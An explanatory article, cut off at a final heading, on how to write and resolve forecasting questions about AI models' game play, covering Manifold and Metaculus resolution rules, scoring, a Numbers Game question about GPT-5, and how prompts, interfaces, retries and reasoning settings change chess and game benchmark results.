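# Writing and resolving forecasting questions about how well AI systems play games

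## What a question about game play has to settle in advance

A forecasting question is about a future event and is worded so that people can put a probability on the answer today and check it later. Websites such as Metaculus and Manifold host such questions on elections, prices, epidemics and artificial intelligence. Some are about whether the next language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) will play chess, a card game or a simple counting game to a stated standard. Games have fixed rules and a clear end, but somebody still has to play the model to find out the answer, and the question's author has to decide beforehand how the model will be tested.

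### How questions are answered and scored

On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities directly, and the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Manifold is a prediction market, where people trade Yes and No shares using a play currency called mana. A Yes share pays 1 mana if the answer is Yes and nothing otherwise, so its price can be read as a probability. In an example from Manifold's FAQ, a trader who pays 0.50 mana for a share with a 60% chance of paying 1 expects to gain 0.10. That gives the trader a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up towards 0.60.

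A question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide its answer. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, they are forecasting different things, and one of them will probably get a bad score without having made a bad forecast. The combined probability also becomes hard to interpret, because it mixes answers to two questions. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include the clairvoyance test, which goes back to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. The examples that struggle to pass include "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?"

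The resolver is the person or body that applies the criteria and declares the answer. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can do this. On Manifold, the question's creator does it and may use their own judgment. Moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances.

When a question has no fair answer, the resolver can annul it, which closes it without a Yes or No and leaves every forecast unscored. Metaculus uses "Annulled" when the question is unclear but the facts are not in doubt. It uses "Ambiguous" when the facts are uncertain, and those forecasts also go unscored. Manifold's equivalent is N/A, which returns traders' mana and takes back any profit they made by selling early. Question authors on Manifold cannot count on this option, since only moderators and staff can resolve a question N/A.

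Scores reward forecasters for saying what they believe. A simple one is the Brier score, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as the squared error, (Y − q)², where q is the forecast probability of Yes and Y is the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). A forecast of 66% receives a penalty of 0.34² = 0.116 if the answer is Yes and 0.66² = 0.436 if it is No.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p and announces q. The penalty they should expect is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. With p = 0.66, the expected penalty is 0.224 for an honest forecast and 0.282 for an exaggerated 90%. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper, because somebody who believed 66% would do best by announcing 100%. Metaculus bases its scores on a logarithmic rule, which is also proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*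 explains that this rule gives a score of minus infinity to anyone who put 0% on the correct outcome.

A proper scoring rule does not correct for a forecaster and a resolver reading the criteria differently. A forecaster who is 90% sure of Yes under their own reading receives a Brier penalty of 0.81 if the resolver's reading leads to No.

### Why an election is easier

Manifold's FAQ uses the example "Will Democrats win the 2024 US presidential election?" The election takes place whether or not anyone forecasts it. Officials count the ballots, newspapers report the result, and the resolver resolves the question from those reports.

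Such questions can still go wrong. Metaculus allows an election question to be resolved on the first call and changed if the final count disagrees. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power. The small print counts his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and the column discusses whether half an hour stuck in an elevator would qualify. Even so, whoever resolves such a question works from a record made by other people.

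Some questions about AI models work the same way. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) resolved to 7 August 2025, based on a public announcement. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* resolved No a day later, and the resolver only had to check the company's statements for a claim that it had reached artificial general intelligence.

How well GPT-5 plays a particular game is different, because there is no result to look up unless somebody runs the games. The tester's choices can also change the result.

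The experiment can be quick if the author has planned it. For Manifold's *Will GPT-5 like to delve?*, the author planned to send GPT-5 the same request ten times, asking for an introduction to an article about global warming and the indigenous people of Finland. The question would resolve Yes if at least five replies contained "delve", and No otherwise. The author had already tried the request on two older models, which used the word in ten and eight replies out of ten. This question, too, resolved No on 8 August.

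Leaving the tester unnamed is riskier. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2 of the first 5 new Project Euler problems?* concerns a series of mathematical programming puzzles. Its creator planned to rely on the first public report of anyone trying the model on problems newer than the model. After GPT-5 came out, a commenter pointed to results in which it had solved about half of the most recent problems, but none of them counted because they were all older than GPT-5.

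The need for an experiment also affects where an author can post the question. Metaculus rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it judges them important enough, and it does not let authors resolve their own. This rules out most questions that the author plans to resolve by, say, playing the system 20 times and reporting the results. Manifold allows such questions, but resolving them then depends on one person playing the games.

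### The Numbers Game question as posted

Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be at least a tiny bit strategic at the "Numbers Game"?* is a plan of this form, written before GPT-5 existed. In the game, two players take turns picking a number from 1 to 10 and adding it to a running total. The first player to bring the total to 30 or more wins.

In the author's sample game, the players pick 10, 5, 7 and 8. The totals run 10, 15, 22, 30, and the second player wins. The first player made an unforced mistake by picking 7, which is a move that lets the opponent win immediately when another move would not have. Any total from 20 to 29 lets the opponent win on the next move, and the first player could have stayed below 20 by adding 4 or less to 15. A player who faces a total of 19 cannot make an unforced mistake, because every legal number brings the total to between 20 and 29.

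The author reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (the latter tried through Microsoft's Bing) made unforced mistakes "essentially every time", but gives no count. In one game in the post, the model added 6 to reach exactly 20, so its opponent could reach 30 by adding 10.

The idea came from a Twitter thread by Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta who collects tasks that language models fail at. In an interview, *How to outwit generative AI*, Fraser says that when he posts a screenshot of a failure, other people reply with screenshots of the same prompt working. A model can answer the same input differently each time, so one game would be very weak evidence that it plays well or badly.

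As soon as the author has access to GPT-5, they will give it the prompt shown in a screenshot in the post and play 20 games, drawing each of their own numbers uniformly at random from 1 to 10. The question resolves Yes or No depending on whether GPT-5 makes no unforced mistakes in 90% of the games. The author also promises not to hint at strategy or improve the prompt during the games.

### The decisions, and the gaps

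Short as it is, this plan touches on everything the author of such a question has to decide:

- the game, and the measure of good play
- the prompt, and the harness that connects the model to the game
- the opponent
- the number of games and the pass mark
- the form of the question and its deadline
- the source of the answer
- the handling of whatever model the company actually releases

The measure is one of the better choices, because an opponent who picks at random will often fail to punish a bad move (from a total of 24, only five of the ten possible numbers win), so counting wins would miss many mistakes. Some question writers do get the measure wrong. On a Manifold question about whether GPT-5 would reach a chess rating of 2000, commenters asked whether that meant the international federation's rating, one from a list for chess programs, or the one on the website Lichess.

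The Numbers Game question does not specify who moves first. The first player can force a win by opening with 8, but the test counts mistakes rather than wins, so the omission may have little effect on the score. Even so, two honest testers could run different experiments under the same criteria.

Illegal replies are more troublesome. GPT-5 might answer 0 or 12, name two numbers at once, or get the running total wrong and play on from there. The post does not even require whole numbers. If the total is 19 and the model replies 11, it reaches 30 by breaking the rules. On a literal reading, it has still made no unforced mistake, because it never left the total within the opponent's reach. A chess question on Manifold covered illegal moves in advance. Three of them lose the game, and a harmless variation in how the model writes a move does not count as one.

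A harness is the software between the model and the game. It shows the model the position, reads its reply and enforces the rules, and it may add memory or tools. The author of the Numbers Game does this work by hand, and the written part of the post does not specify whether the model is reminded of the total on each turn. When a harness could do more, question authors tend to limit what it may do. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games* requires the AI to play to the standard of an unpractised amateur and gives programmers days, not months, to connect it to a game. Manifold's *AI beats Minecraft (RSG) in under 10 minutes before 2028?* allows supporting software but not human help or slowing down the game's clock.

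The Numbers Game question gives its prompt only as an image. Stored copies of the page are missing that screenshot, so they lack the exact wording the test depends on. They are also missing a link to a partner question. Typing the prompt out is safer, although formatting can still be lost. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* includes a prompt typed out from a picture in a tweet, with a note that the original's tabs would not reproduce.

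A commenter pointed out that the 90% sentence about the pass mark can be read two ways, and the stored copies show no reply from the author. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* calls for authors to clarify criteria that prove too vague. The "delve" author avoided the problem by stating the conditions for Yes and No as plain counts.

The Numbers Game question also sets no deadline for playing the games and includes no commitment to publish them. The chess question commits its author to posting the moves of each game before resolving, and to resolving N/A if a model is clearly never coming out. If a Manifold author goes quiet and the criteria are unclear, moderators first try to contact the author, and may wait a couple of months. Three moderators can then resolve the question if they all agree on how to read the criteria. Otherwise, it resolves N/A.

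The name "GPT-5" also covered several models. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, has separate test results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. The smaller versions did not always perform worse. In a card-game test, *GPT-5 can beat some of the harder missions*, the full GPT-5 completed every easy and medium mission, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano won in the fewest possible tricks more often than the full model did.

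A question also has to settle which version of a model will play, and with what settings. Lunt, in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, ran a small board-game tournament between models, humans and a random player, and listed GPT-5 with its reasoning effort at "medium", a setting that governs how much work the model does before it replies. The Numbers Game post gives no such setting. Its phrase "As soon as I have access" suggests the first version available to the author, but a tester who started late would have had more versions to choose from, since Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a new GPT-5 model before March 31, 2026?* resolved Yes that February. Another author on Manifold planned for the opposite problem, a flagship model released under a different name, and promised to put any doubtful case to a poll.

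Searches found neither a resolution to the Numbers Game question nor any report of the 20 games, although GPT-5 has been available since August 2025. The stored copies show the question still open at 66%, with 2026 as its closing year. They are undated, so the 66% can't be treated as a current forecast. The original page on Manifold is the place to check for an answer.

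## Choosing the game and what counts as playing it well

People who ask how well GPT-5 will play a game usually care about more than the game. They may want to know whether the model follows rules, looks ahead, can learn an unfamiliar game, or can finish a long one. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another, so the question writer has to choose a game that requires the right ability and a score that measures it.

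The Numbers Game suits a question about whether a model can plan ahead. Its rules are short, a game takes a few turns, and anybody can check a move with simple addition. But it barely tests whether a model can learn a complicated game or keep track of one for an hour. Chess has many more rules, but it appears often in models' training data. Video games with several levels are better for testing whether a model can play a game through to the end.

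### The winning strategy, and a weaker test

The winning strategy in the Numbers Game comes from working backwards from 30. A player who faces a total from 20 to 29 can win at once, so a player should aim to leave the opponent at 19. The opponent must then add some number n from 1 to 10, and the player replies with 11 − n. This reply is always legal, because 11 − n is also from 1 to 10, and it wins because 19 + n + (11 − n) = 30.

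The same reasoning applies one round earlier. A player who leaves a total of 8 can again answer n with 11 − n, which brings the total to 19. Subtracting another 11 would give a negative total, so 8 is the earliest target, and the first player can win by opening with it. After any other opening, the second player can win by bringing the total to 8 or 19. For example, a reply of 5 to an opening of 3 makes 8, and a reply of 9 to an opening of 10 makes 19.

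The test on Manifold only counts unforced mistakes, which is much less demanding:

| Total the model faces | Numbers that avoid an unforced mistake | Numbers that secure the win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | Any | The one that makes 8 |
| 8 | Any | None |
| 9 to 18 | Any that leave 19 or less | The one that makes 19 |
| 19 | Any | None |
| 20 to 29 | Any that reach 30 | Any that reach 30 |

Suppose a player finishes whenever it can, and otherwise avoids leaving a total from 20 to 29 if it can. This player looks only one move ahead and takes no account of 8's importance, but it never makes an unforced mistake. At a total of 12, it might add 1, when adding 7 is the winning move.

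A stricter test would have the model move first and count only the games in which it leaves 8, then 19, then reaches 30. The one-move player, which scores 100% on the post's measure, would pass this test in about 3% of games against a random opponent if it chose evenly among the numbers it considers safe. It would have a 1 in 10 chance of opening with 8 and then, on average, a 29% chance of making 19.

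The weaker measure does fit a question about being "at least a tiny bit strategic", but a model could do fairly well on it without looking ahead. Early moves cannot be mistakes, because no legal number takes a total of 9 or less past 19. A model that habitually added 1 would also avoid mistakes up to a total of 18, and only its failure to win from 20 or above would reveal the lack of strategy. The post describes a mistake as bringing the total into the range where the opponent can win. A lenient tester might not count a missed win from 20, arguing that the total was already in that range, so the author should state that a missed win counts as a mistake.

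### What each measure hides

Wins are the easiest thing to count, but they depend partly on luck, and counting them can reward players for pursuing the wrong goal. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament of betting games among twelve language models, which were told to win as many chips as possible. Ranking the models by deals won gave a somewhat different order from ranking them by chips (the correlation was 0.77). A player can win many small pots and still lose chips overall by losing a few large ones.

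For a forecaster interested in rule-following, the share of legal moves is a more direct measure, though a legal move can still be a terrible one. How the tester handles illegal moves can also affect the results more than anything else does. This happened in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026), which gave models 1,500 chess positions and asked for one move in each.

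The quality of a chess move can be measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A strong chess program evaluates the position before and after the move, and the drop in its evaluation is the move's loss. A move that loses under 10 centipawns is about as good as the program's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. One study that used this measure capped the loss at 1,000 centipawns and gave every illegal move that maximum.

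Scored this way, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) did worse than a random mover, except for GPT-5 in well-known positions. A random mover that picks only legal moves is never penalized. With illegal moves left out, GPT-5 lost about 26 centipawns per move in the well-known positions, roughly a quarter of the random mover's loss. But leaving out illegal moves may keep only the positions that the model found easier.

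An illegal-move count can partly measure errors in notation. In the same experiment, 14.4% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers were not valid chess notation, against 0.07% of GPT-4o's, and the researchers counted these as illegal moves. Lunt, by contrast, planned for players to forfeit a board game only after more than 20 illegal attempts in a row. Under that rule, a model could try illegal moves throughout a game and still appear in the results as the winner.

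Counting mistakes per move measures the quality of play more directly, but it requires a way to recognise mistakes, such as simple arithmetic in the Numbers Game or a strong program in chess. The question writer also has to decide whether to count by move or by game. A model that errs on 5% of the moves where an error is possible will make three such moves without a mistake 86% of the time, but thirty only 21% of the time. A pass mark of 90% mistake-free games is therefore far harder to reach in a long game than in a short one.

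A question about a long game can count partial progress or only completion. *GameWorld* (2026) tested models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games and found that the models often made partial progress but were far from completing tasks reliably. Results like these could resolve a question about average progress as Yes and a question about completion as No.

The time a player needs to learn a game is the hardest of these measures to define. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, including GPT-5.2, with 106 people on 100 short video games. Each person had a single 120-second session with a game, so the score reflects both how fast they learned it and how well they then played. The models also had 120 seconds of game time, but the software paused the game every second while they chose their moves. In real time, the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

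The best model reached 8.5% of the typical human score. That figure is a geometric mean across the games, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a few very low scores pull it far below the ordinary average. The models scored almost nothing on 30 to 40% of the games, and between 10 and 30% of the human level on most of the others.

Suppose a model scores 20 on two thirds of the games and 1 on the rest, where the typical person scores 100. Its ordinary average is about 14 and its geometric mean is about 7, so with a pass mark of 10 it passes only if the ordinary average is used. The paper's abstract is even less precise. It states that the best models score below 10% of the human average "on the majority of the games", which is hard to reconcile with the spread of scores in the results.

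### When the model may already know the game

A model may play a famous game partly from memory, because the text it was trained on includes books, discussions and records of that game. *LLM CHESS* (2025) argues that chess resists memorisation because it has so many possible positions. That is true of the middle of a game, but the openings are very well known.

Pleiss and colleagues designed their positions to test this. A third of them occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For another third, the researchers played ten random moves for each side and threw out any position already in the database. For the last third, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, so most of these positions are very unlikely to arise in a real game.

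The rules are the same in all three groups of positions, but the models broke them much more often in some groups than in others. With little or no reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of the well-known positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves and 51.6% of the scattered ones. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2%, 17% and 72%. The results on move quality are harder to interpret, because scattered positions may be more difficult and the study did not include human players for comparison. All of these models have since been replaced by newer ones.

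With more reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell from about 850 centipawns to 299 in the scattered positions and from about 50 to 12 in the well-known ones, but the ratio between the two losses grew from about 16 to 25. A question about whether that ratio would shrink would therefore resolve No, even though the model improved on both kinds of position.

Chess testers can easily create unfamiliar positions. In *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, the author played a bizarre opening to show that ChatGPT could still make legal moves, but made no claim that it played well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, plays the first six full moves at random when it makes chess puzzles. Neither method needs new rules, but a random start can give one side a large advantage, which matters if the forecasting question is resolved by counting wins.

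A small game can also become familiar to models, and the forecasting question itself may be the reason. The Numbers Game page on Manifold includes a winning sequence (8, 1, 10, 1, 10), and a commenter explains the full strategy, which is to open with 8 and then answer each number with the one that makes the pair sum to 11, bringing the total to 19 on the next turn. A model trained on that page could repeat the strategy and get a perfect score without working it out. Developers do not disclose their training data in enough detail for an outsider to rule this out.

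One defence is to keep most of the games private, as Ying and colleagues did when they published 10% of theirs. Forecasters then have to trust whoever holds the hidden games, and cannot check for themselves whether a disputed result was fair.

### Changing the rules

A rule change can make memorised play less useful while keeping the game easy to explain. In 2022, before GPT-4 came out, a contributor to the forum thread *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* proposed chess in which a pawn can advance up to six squares on its first move. They gave a 70% chance that GPT-4 would fail to explain how this would affect strategy. They also gave a 90% chance that no AI would be able to beat a human at the variant within two years without training on it, though training on ordinary chess was allowed.

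The exclusion makes sense, since a company could train a model on a variant until the variant was no longer new to it. The thread gives an example of such training, with tens of thousands of synthetic board games and dialogues about them. But a resolver would struggle to enforce the exclusion, partly because training data may be undisclosed. Somebody also replied with the case of a chess program that practises the new rules against itself for 20 minutes before playing. They thought this would be legitimate if the human had 20 minutes to think, but the prediction's wording seems to forbid it.

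"Beat a human" also covers everyone from a beginner to a grandmaster. The prediction about explaining strategy depends even more on judgment, because a good answer had to be unobvious and come with a plausible reason, even if play might later prove it wrong. The author listed examples of good answers, and when GPT-3 gave a better response to a longer prompt, a commenter pointed out that it matched one of them.

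Lunt's tournament paired each familiar game with a less familiar one: chess with Fantastical chess, small-board Go with Shove, and Connect 4 with Hugs and Kisses. Lunt judged the games in each pair to be roughly similar in complexity, so if a model does well at Connect 4 and badly at Hugs and Kisses, familiarity is a likely explanation. But Lunt planned for each player to meet each of the others once per game, so a player's record in any one game would come from only five matches.

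Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* describes a proposed challenge in which AI systems would have to adapt to new rules on the fly. It mentions Martin Gardner's variants of tic-tac-toe, including one in which the first player to make three in a row loses, so somebody who had memorised the ordinary game would have to reverse their strategy.

The rules of the Numbers Game are easy to change. The author could promise to draw a new target and a new largest number after the model is released. With a target of 50 and numbers from 1 to 12, the totals to leave are 11, 24 and 37, and the reply to n is 13 − n. A model that opened with a memorised 8 would leave its opponent in a winning position. The criteria stay exact because the same arithmetic determines whether each move is correct. The main drawback is that older models' results on the original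 game are no longer comparable, so the author would have to test those models again.

### Generating new games

GENSTRAT replaces the rules altogether. Its generator builds two-player betting games from decks, private hands, betting rounds, auctions and chances to peek at a card, and adds conditions that determine which part comes next. A number called a seed fixes the random choices, so the same seed and settings always produce the same game. One game has eight cards, each player holds three, and every king takes 3 points off its owner's score at the end.

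Many of these combinations make poor games. The program plays each candidate with random moves and rejects it if, for instance, one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner. It kept 2,000 of the 12,351 candidates. The researchers chose 50 of those to be as different from one another as possible and ran just over 40,000 matches.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at +0.72 chips per game, though the researchers could not be sure it was better than the next three models. Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest, at −2.56. The models differed most in games where the best move depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the third of games with the least such dependence and 5.0 in the third with the most. A question writer who wants to test how well models look ahead would do well to draw games with high dependence.

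The ratings also predicted the order of the models on games outside the 50, with a rank correlation of 0.96 on ten fresh games and 0.83 on ten generated games without betting. A fresh game rules out a memorised solution, but a model can still use general skill from poker or elsewhere. Shadarevian and colleagues count that skill as part of what they want to measure. A forecaster who wants to know whether a model can learn from nothing would need a different test.

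Some features of GENSTRAT would cause problems in a forecasting question. The ratings add up to zero across the twelve models, so a newcomer's rating depends on which other models take part. The models also pick from a menu of legal actions, so the test measures very little of their ability to follow rules unaided. The 27 games that the researchers solved exactly provide a better standard for a forecast, because they could compare each decision with perfect play. GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as perfect play 99.1% of the time, so a question about these games might be too easy for the next model, and the hardest games are too large to solve.

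New rulebooks also contain new mistakes. Checks after the tournament found one consequential software fault and 12 rulebooks that gave the wrong time for deducting a hidden cost. In corrected reruns, no model moved by more than one place, which is a reassuringly small change in a ranking of twelve. But in a Yes-or-No question, one badly worded rule could put a model close to the pass mark on the wrong side of it. The question writer would need to specify the generator's version, its settings and how seeds are chosen, and decide beforehand how to handle faulty games.

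### Drawing existing games at random

The 2028 question on randomly selected computer games comes from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. The AI has to match an unpractised amateur and improve at a rate within about a factor of ten of the amateur's. It must do this more than half the time across a wide variety of games, such as shooters, strategy games and flight simulators.

This is much closer to what people mean by learning a new game than 20 rounds of counting to 30, but it is far harder to resolve. Commenters on Manifold asked whether an amateur could be a seven-year-old or an adult with thousands of hours in similar games. They also asked whether the AI has to play in real time, and whether "over 50%" would include the many Steam games with hardly any gameplay. One commenter thought an AI playing RuneScape through specially written software already qualified, but another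 replied that it was only carrying out small tasks on request.

The choice of human could easily change the answer to a question about human-level play. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists the scores of one novice and one expert on GameWorld's tasks. On one of the two measures, the novice scored 64.1 and the expert 82.6. A model that scored 70 would have reached human level if the question used the novice as the standard, but not if it used the expert.

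The rate of improvement depends on how time is measured, as in the AI GameStore experiment. If the question measures progress per minute on the clock, models that take 12 to 18 times as long as people may fall outside the factor of ten even when they learn just as much from each minute of play. Measuring progress per minute of game time excludes the pauses.

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) calls for predictions definite enough to be proved wrong and offers about 30 forecasting questions. The Manifold user theshortbread turned one of them into a market, *Chance off-the-shelf AI system can play as well as casual player*, with dates of 2027 and 2030. It concerns an AI that must play an arbitrary turn-based board game after being given its rules.

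The human standard is clearer here. A casual player has often played similar games and has spent several hours on this one, but has never competed or studied strategy. Obviously illegal or nonsensical moves count as failure. The AI also has to follow the game at the table through video and sound, so a model that plays well from a written description could fail by misreading the board.

The criteria allow only family-friendly games found in an ordinary shop, and no human may give the AI extra training on the specific game. A model could still know such a game well from its general training, including Monopoly, the market's own example. The criteria leave out how to choose the games, how many to play and how to judge "roughly as well".

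A question writer can specify precisely how games are drawn, following the example of the AI GameStore work. Ying and colleagues began with the top 100 games in five categories of Apple's App Store in each of 15 countries, and added 500 independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used a language model to find games that a person could play within a few minutes, that had a numerical score and that needed little specialist knowledge. This left 100 games, which the researchers rebuilt in a standard form. Another tester could follow most of these steps, but the selected games were mainly casual, so a Yes based on such a draw would be poor evidence that a model could play a flight simulator or a long strategy game.

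## Fixing the prompt, the interface and the tools

After choosing a game, a question writer has to decide how the model will play it. The same model can score differently on the same game depending on what the harness sends it each turn and what it is allowed to do before it replies.

The Numbers Game has a small example of this. If the tester types "I pick 7", GPT-5 has to add 7 to the previous total of 15 to get 22. Typing "I pick 7, so the total is 22" removes that step. A model that plans well but loses track of the total could fail with the first wording and pass with the second.

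The prompt also has to state the model's goal. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of tournaments between language models on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The poker prompt tells the models to win as many chips as possible on average. The researchers reasoned that without this instruction, a model might sensibly play cautiously to protect its chips, and its results would understate its skill.

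The same prompt also recommends a strategy of playing in a theoretically balanced way and departing from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. That is fair in a contest where every model gets the same advice, but it would give away part of the answer in a question about whether a model can find a strategy by itself. The Numbers Game question's author promised not to hint at strategy, which is the right rule for that question, but the prompt should still explain that the aim is to reach 30 first.

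### Two ways to set up a chess game

Game Arena's chess games and those in *LLM CHESS* both use ordinary rules and text-only interfaces, but the model gets very different information:

| | Game Arena | LLM CHESS |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Sent every turn, as a line of code called FEN | On request, as a board drawn in chess symbols |
| Earlier moves | All of them | None |
| Legal moves | Never listed | Listed on request |
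| How to write a move | Standard notation, such as Nf3 | Start and end squares, such as g1f3 |
| Invalid replies | Three retries, then a loss | A loss after three invalid replies in a row |

In LLM CHESS, each move takes place in a new conversation. The opening message describes the model as a professional chess player with the black pieces and lists three actions: get the board, get the legal moves, or make a move. The model loses the game if it hasn't moved within ten exchanges.

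FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) records where every piece stands, whose turn it is and which castling moves are still available. A drawing of the board doesn't show whether a king has moved and returned to its square, so a model in LLM CHESS has to request the legal moves to find out whether it can castle. Without the earlier moves, it also can't detect whether it is repeating a position, and enough repetitions make the game a draw.

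Game Arena therefore relies more on the model's knowledge of the rules, while LLM CHESS relies more on its ability to use a menu. Many models had trouble using the menu. About 62% of the errors in LLM CHESS were replies that the software could not recognise as one of the three actions, and the other 38% were illegal moves. A question that used this interface to test whether models know how to play chess would partly measure how well they follow the required reply format.

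### Changing one part at a time

LLM CHESS also reports ablations, experiments that change one part of a system to measure its effect. Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, both at low reasoning effort, played 30 games against a random mover with each version of the interface. The scores below are percentages, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Interface | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 73.3 |
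| Board always shown | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always shown | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both always shown, so the only action is to move | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board drawn in plain letters | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board in FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board in FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Earlier moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Earlier moves added, board and legal moves always shown | 66.7 | 95.0 |
| Model plays White | 78.3 | 83.3 |

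A question asking whether o4-mini would score at least 80% would have resolved No with the standard interface and with the version that added the earlier moves, and Yes with the other eight versions. Chance could easily move a 30-game score by about five points, so it may account for the smaller differences, but it is very unlikely to explain a rise from 73.3% to 96.7%.

With the menu, both models could ask for the board and the legal moves. When the menu was removed and the prompt included this information from the start, Grok 3 Mini gained 10 points and o4-mini gained 23.

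The board format greatly affected o4-mini's performance but barely affected Grok 3 Mini's. An author who tested both formats only on Grok 3 Mini would probably have concluded that the choice was harmless.

Removing the list of legal moves lowered o4-mini's score from 95.0 to 86.7 and Grok 3 Mini's from 63.3 to 36.7 when both versions of the prompt used FEN. LLM CHESS makes this fair comparison in its appendix. Its main text instead reports that o4-mini improved by about 10 points without the list, and takes this as a sign that some models do better when left to their own reasoning. But that test also switched the prompt to FEN, because a model without the list needs to know about castling, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing the list.

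Adding the earlier moves raised o4-mini's score by only about 3 points, but its rate of serious blunders fell from 11.2% of moves to 1.6%. Grok 3 Mini's fell from 9.1% to 3.5%. For o4-mini, the change would hardly have affected the result of a question that counted wins, but it would have greatly affected one that counted mistakes, as the Numbers Game question does.

The interface also affects comparisons between models. o4-mini scored higher in all ten versions, but its lead ranged from under 2 points (with the earlier moves added) to 50 points (without the list of legal moves). A question about whether one model will beat another by some margin therefore needs to specify the interface as carefully as a question about a single score does.

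### An early report about notation

The idea that format matters in chess goes back to reports about GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Testers gave it the record of a game in standard notation and took whatever it wrote next as its move. It played surprisingly well this way, while chat models played badly. *LLM CHESS* cites work of this kind by Mathieu Acher (2023) and the blogger Dynomight (2024), and warns that such findings often come from a few models, fixed game records or idealised prompts.

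One plausible explanation is that the training data contained many game records, so continuing one was a familiar task. But the instruct and chat versions were also trained differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the notation.

Later tests have not settled the matter. LLM CHESS tested four chat versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. All four lost every game because of repeated invalid replies, so the results show almost nothing about how well they could play. LLM CHESS did not test the instruct version or prompt any model to continue a game record, so its results are compatible with the early reports. In 2023, a question about whether "GPT-3.5" could complete a game of chess might have resolved Yes with one version and prompt and No with another.

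### Illegal replies and retries

A model that occasionally makes illegal moves can forfeit most of its games or almost none, depending on the retry rule. Suppose 5% of a model's replies are illegal and it has to make 40 moves in a game. If the first illegal reply loses the game, the model will complete only 13% of its games. If it gets three retries per move, it loses only after four illegal replies on the same move, and it will complete more than 99.9% of its games.

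This calculation assumes that retries are independent. A model that has misread the board may well repeat its mistake, so retries would help less than calculated.

The error message a model receives after an illegal move also matters. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tell the model only that the move is invalid, without a reason or alternatives. The message in LLM CHESS names the illegal move and includes the position in FEN. A model that makes an illegal move there gets a description of the board that a model making only legal moves never sees, and the ablations suggest that this description helped o4-mini.

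The author also has to decide what happens when the retries run out. In Game Arena's poker, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check if there is no bet to answer, and otherwise a fold. The penalty is usually small, so a model can break the rules repeatedly and still score well. An equivalent rule in the Numbers Game might replace an illegal reply with a 1, which would be too generous because adding 1 is safe for most of the game.

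Some apparent errors come from how the software reads replies. Game Arena's chess harness accepts moves with small notation errors, such as a missing check symbol. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. According to the foundation's guide *Benchmarking agent*, the test software accepts either ordinary text containing the name of an available action or a structured reply containing exactly one action.

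Replies in ordinary text are easier for the model to write but harder to interpret. In the Numbers Game, GPT-5 might reply, "8 would take us to 23, so I'll pick 4." A program that takes the first number it finds will play 8 instead of 4 and record an unforced mistake. The author can avoid this by asking for the number alone on the last line and having the program read only that line.

### Reasoning effort and time limits

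In LLM CHESS's larger sets of games against a random mover, o4-mini scored 71% at low reasoning effort, 84% at medium and 96% at high. The difference between low and high is about as large as the biggest gain from changing the interface.

More effort also takes longer. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes failed to answer within the software's ten-minute limit, especially at higher settings. The researchers left these games out of the results against the random mover but counted them as losses against a chess program. They blame the timeouts for the lower ranking of some models at higher effort. An author may write "at the highest available setting" to give the model its best chance, but with a strict time limit, that setting could make its results worse.

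The criteria should therefore state the time limit and what happens when the model exceeds it. Game Arena allows an hour for each poker action. The criteria should also name a fallback setting, since ARC Prize warns in its testing policy that it may be unable to publish a result for every level, partly because of timeouts. "Default settings" is a short way to specify the setting, but it leaves the choice to the developer, who can change it between the day the question opens and the day of the test.

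### What the model can remember

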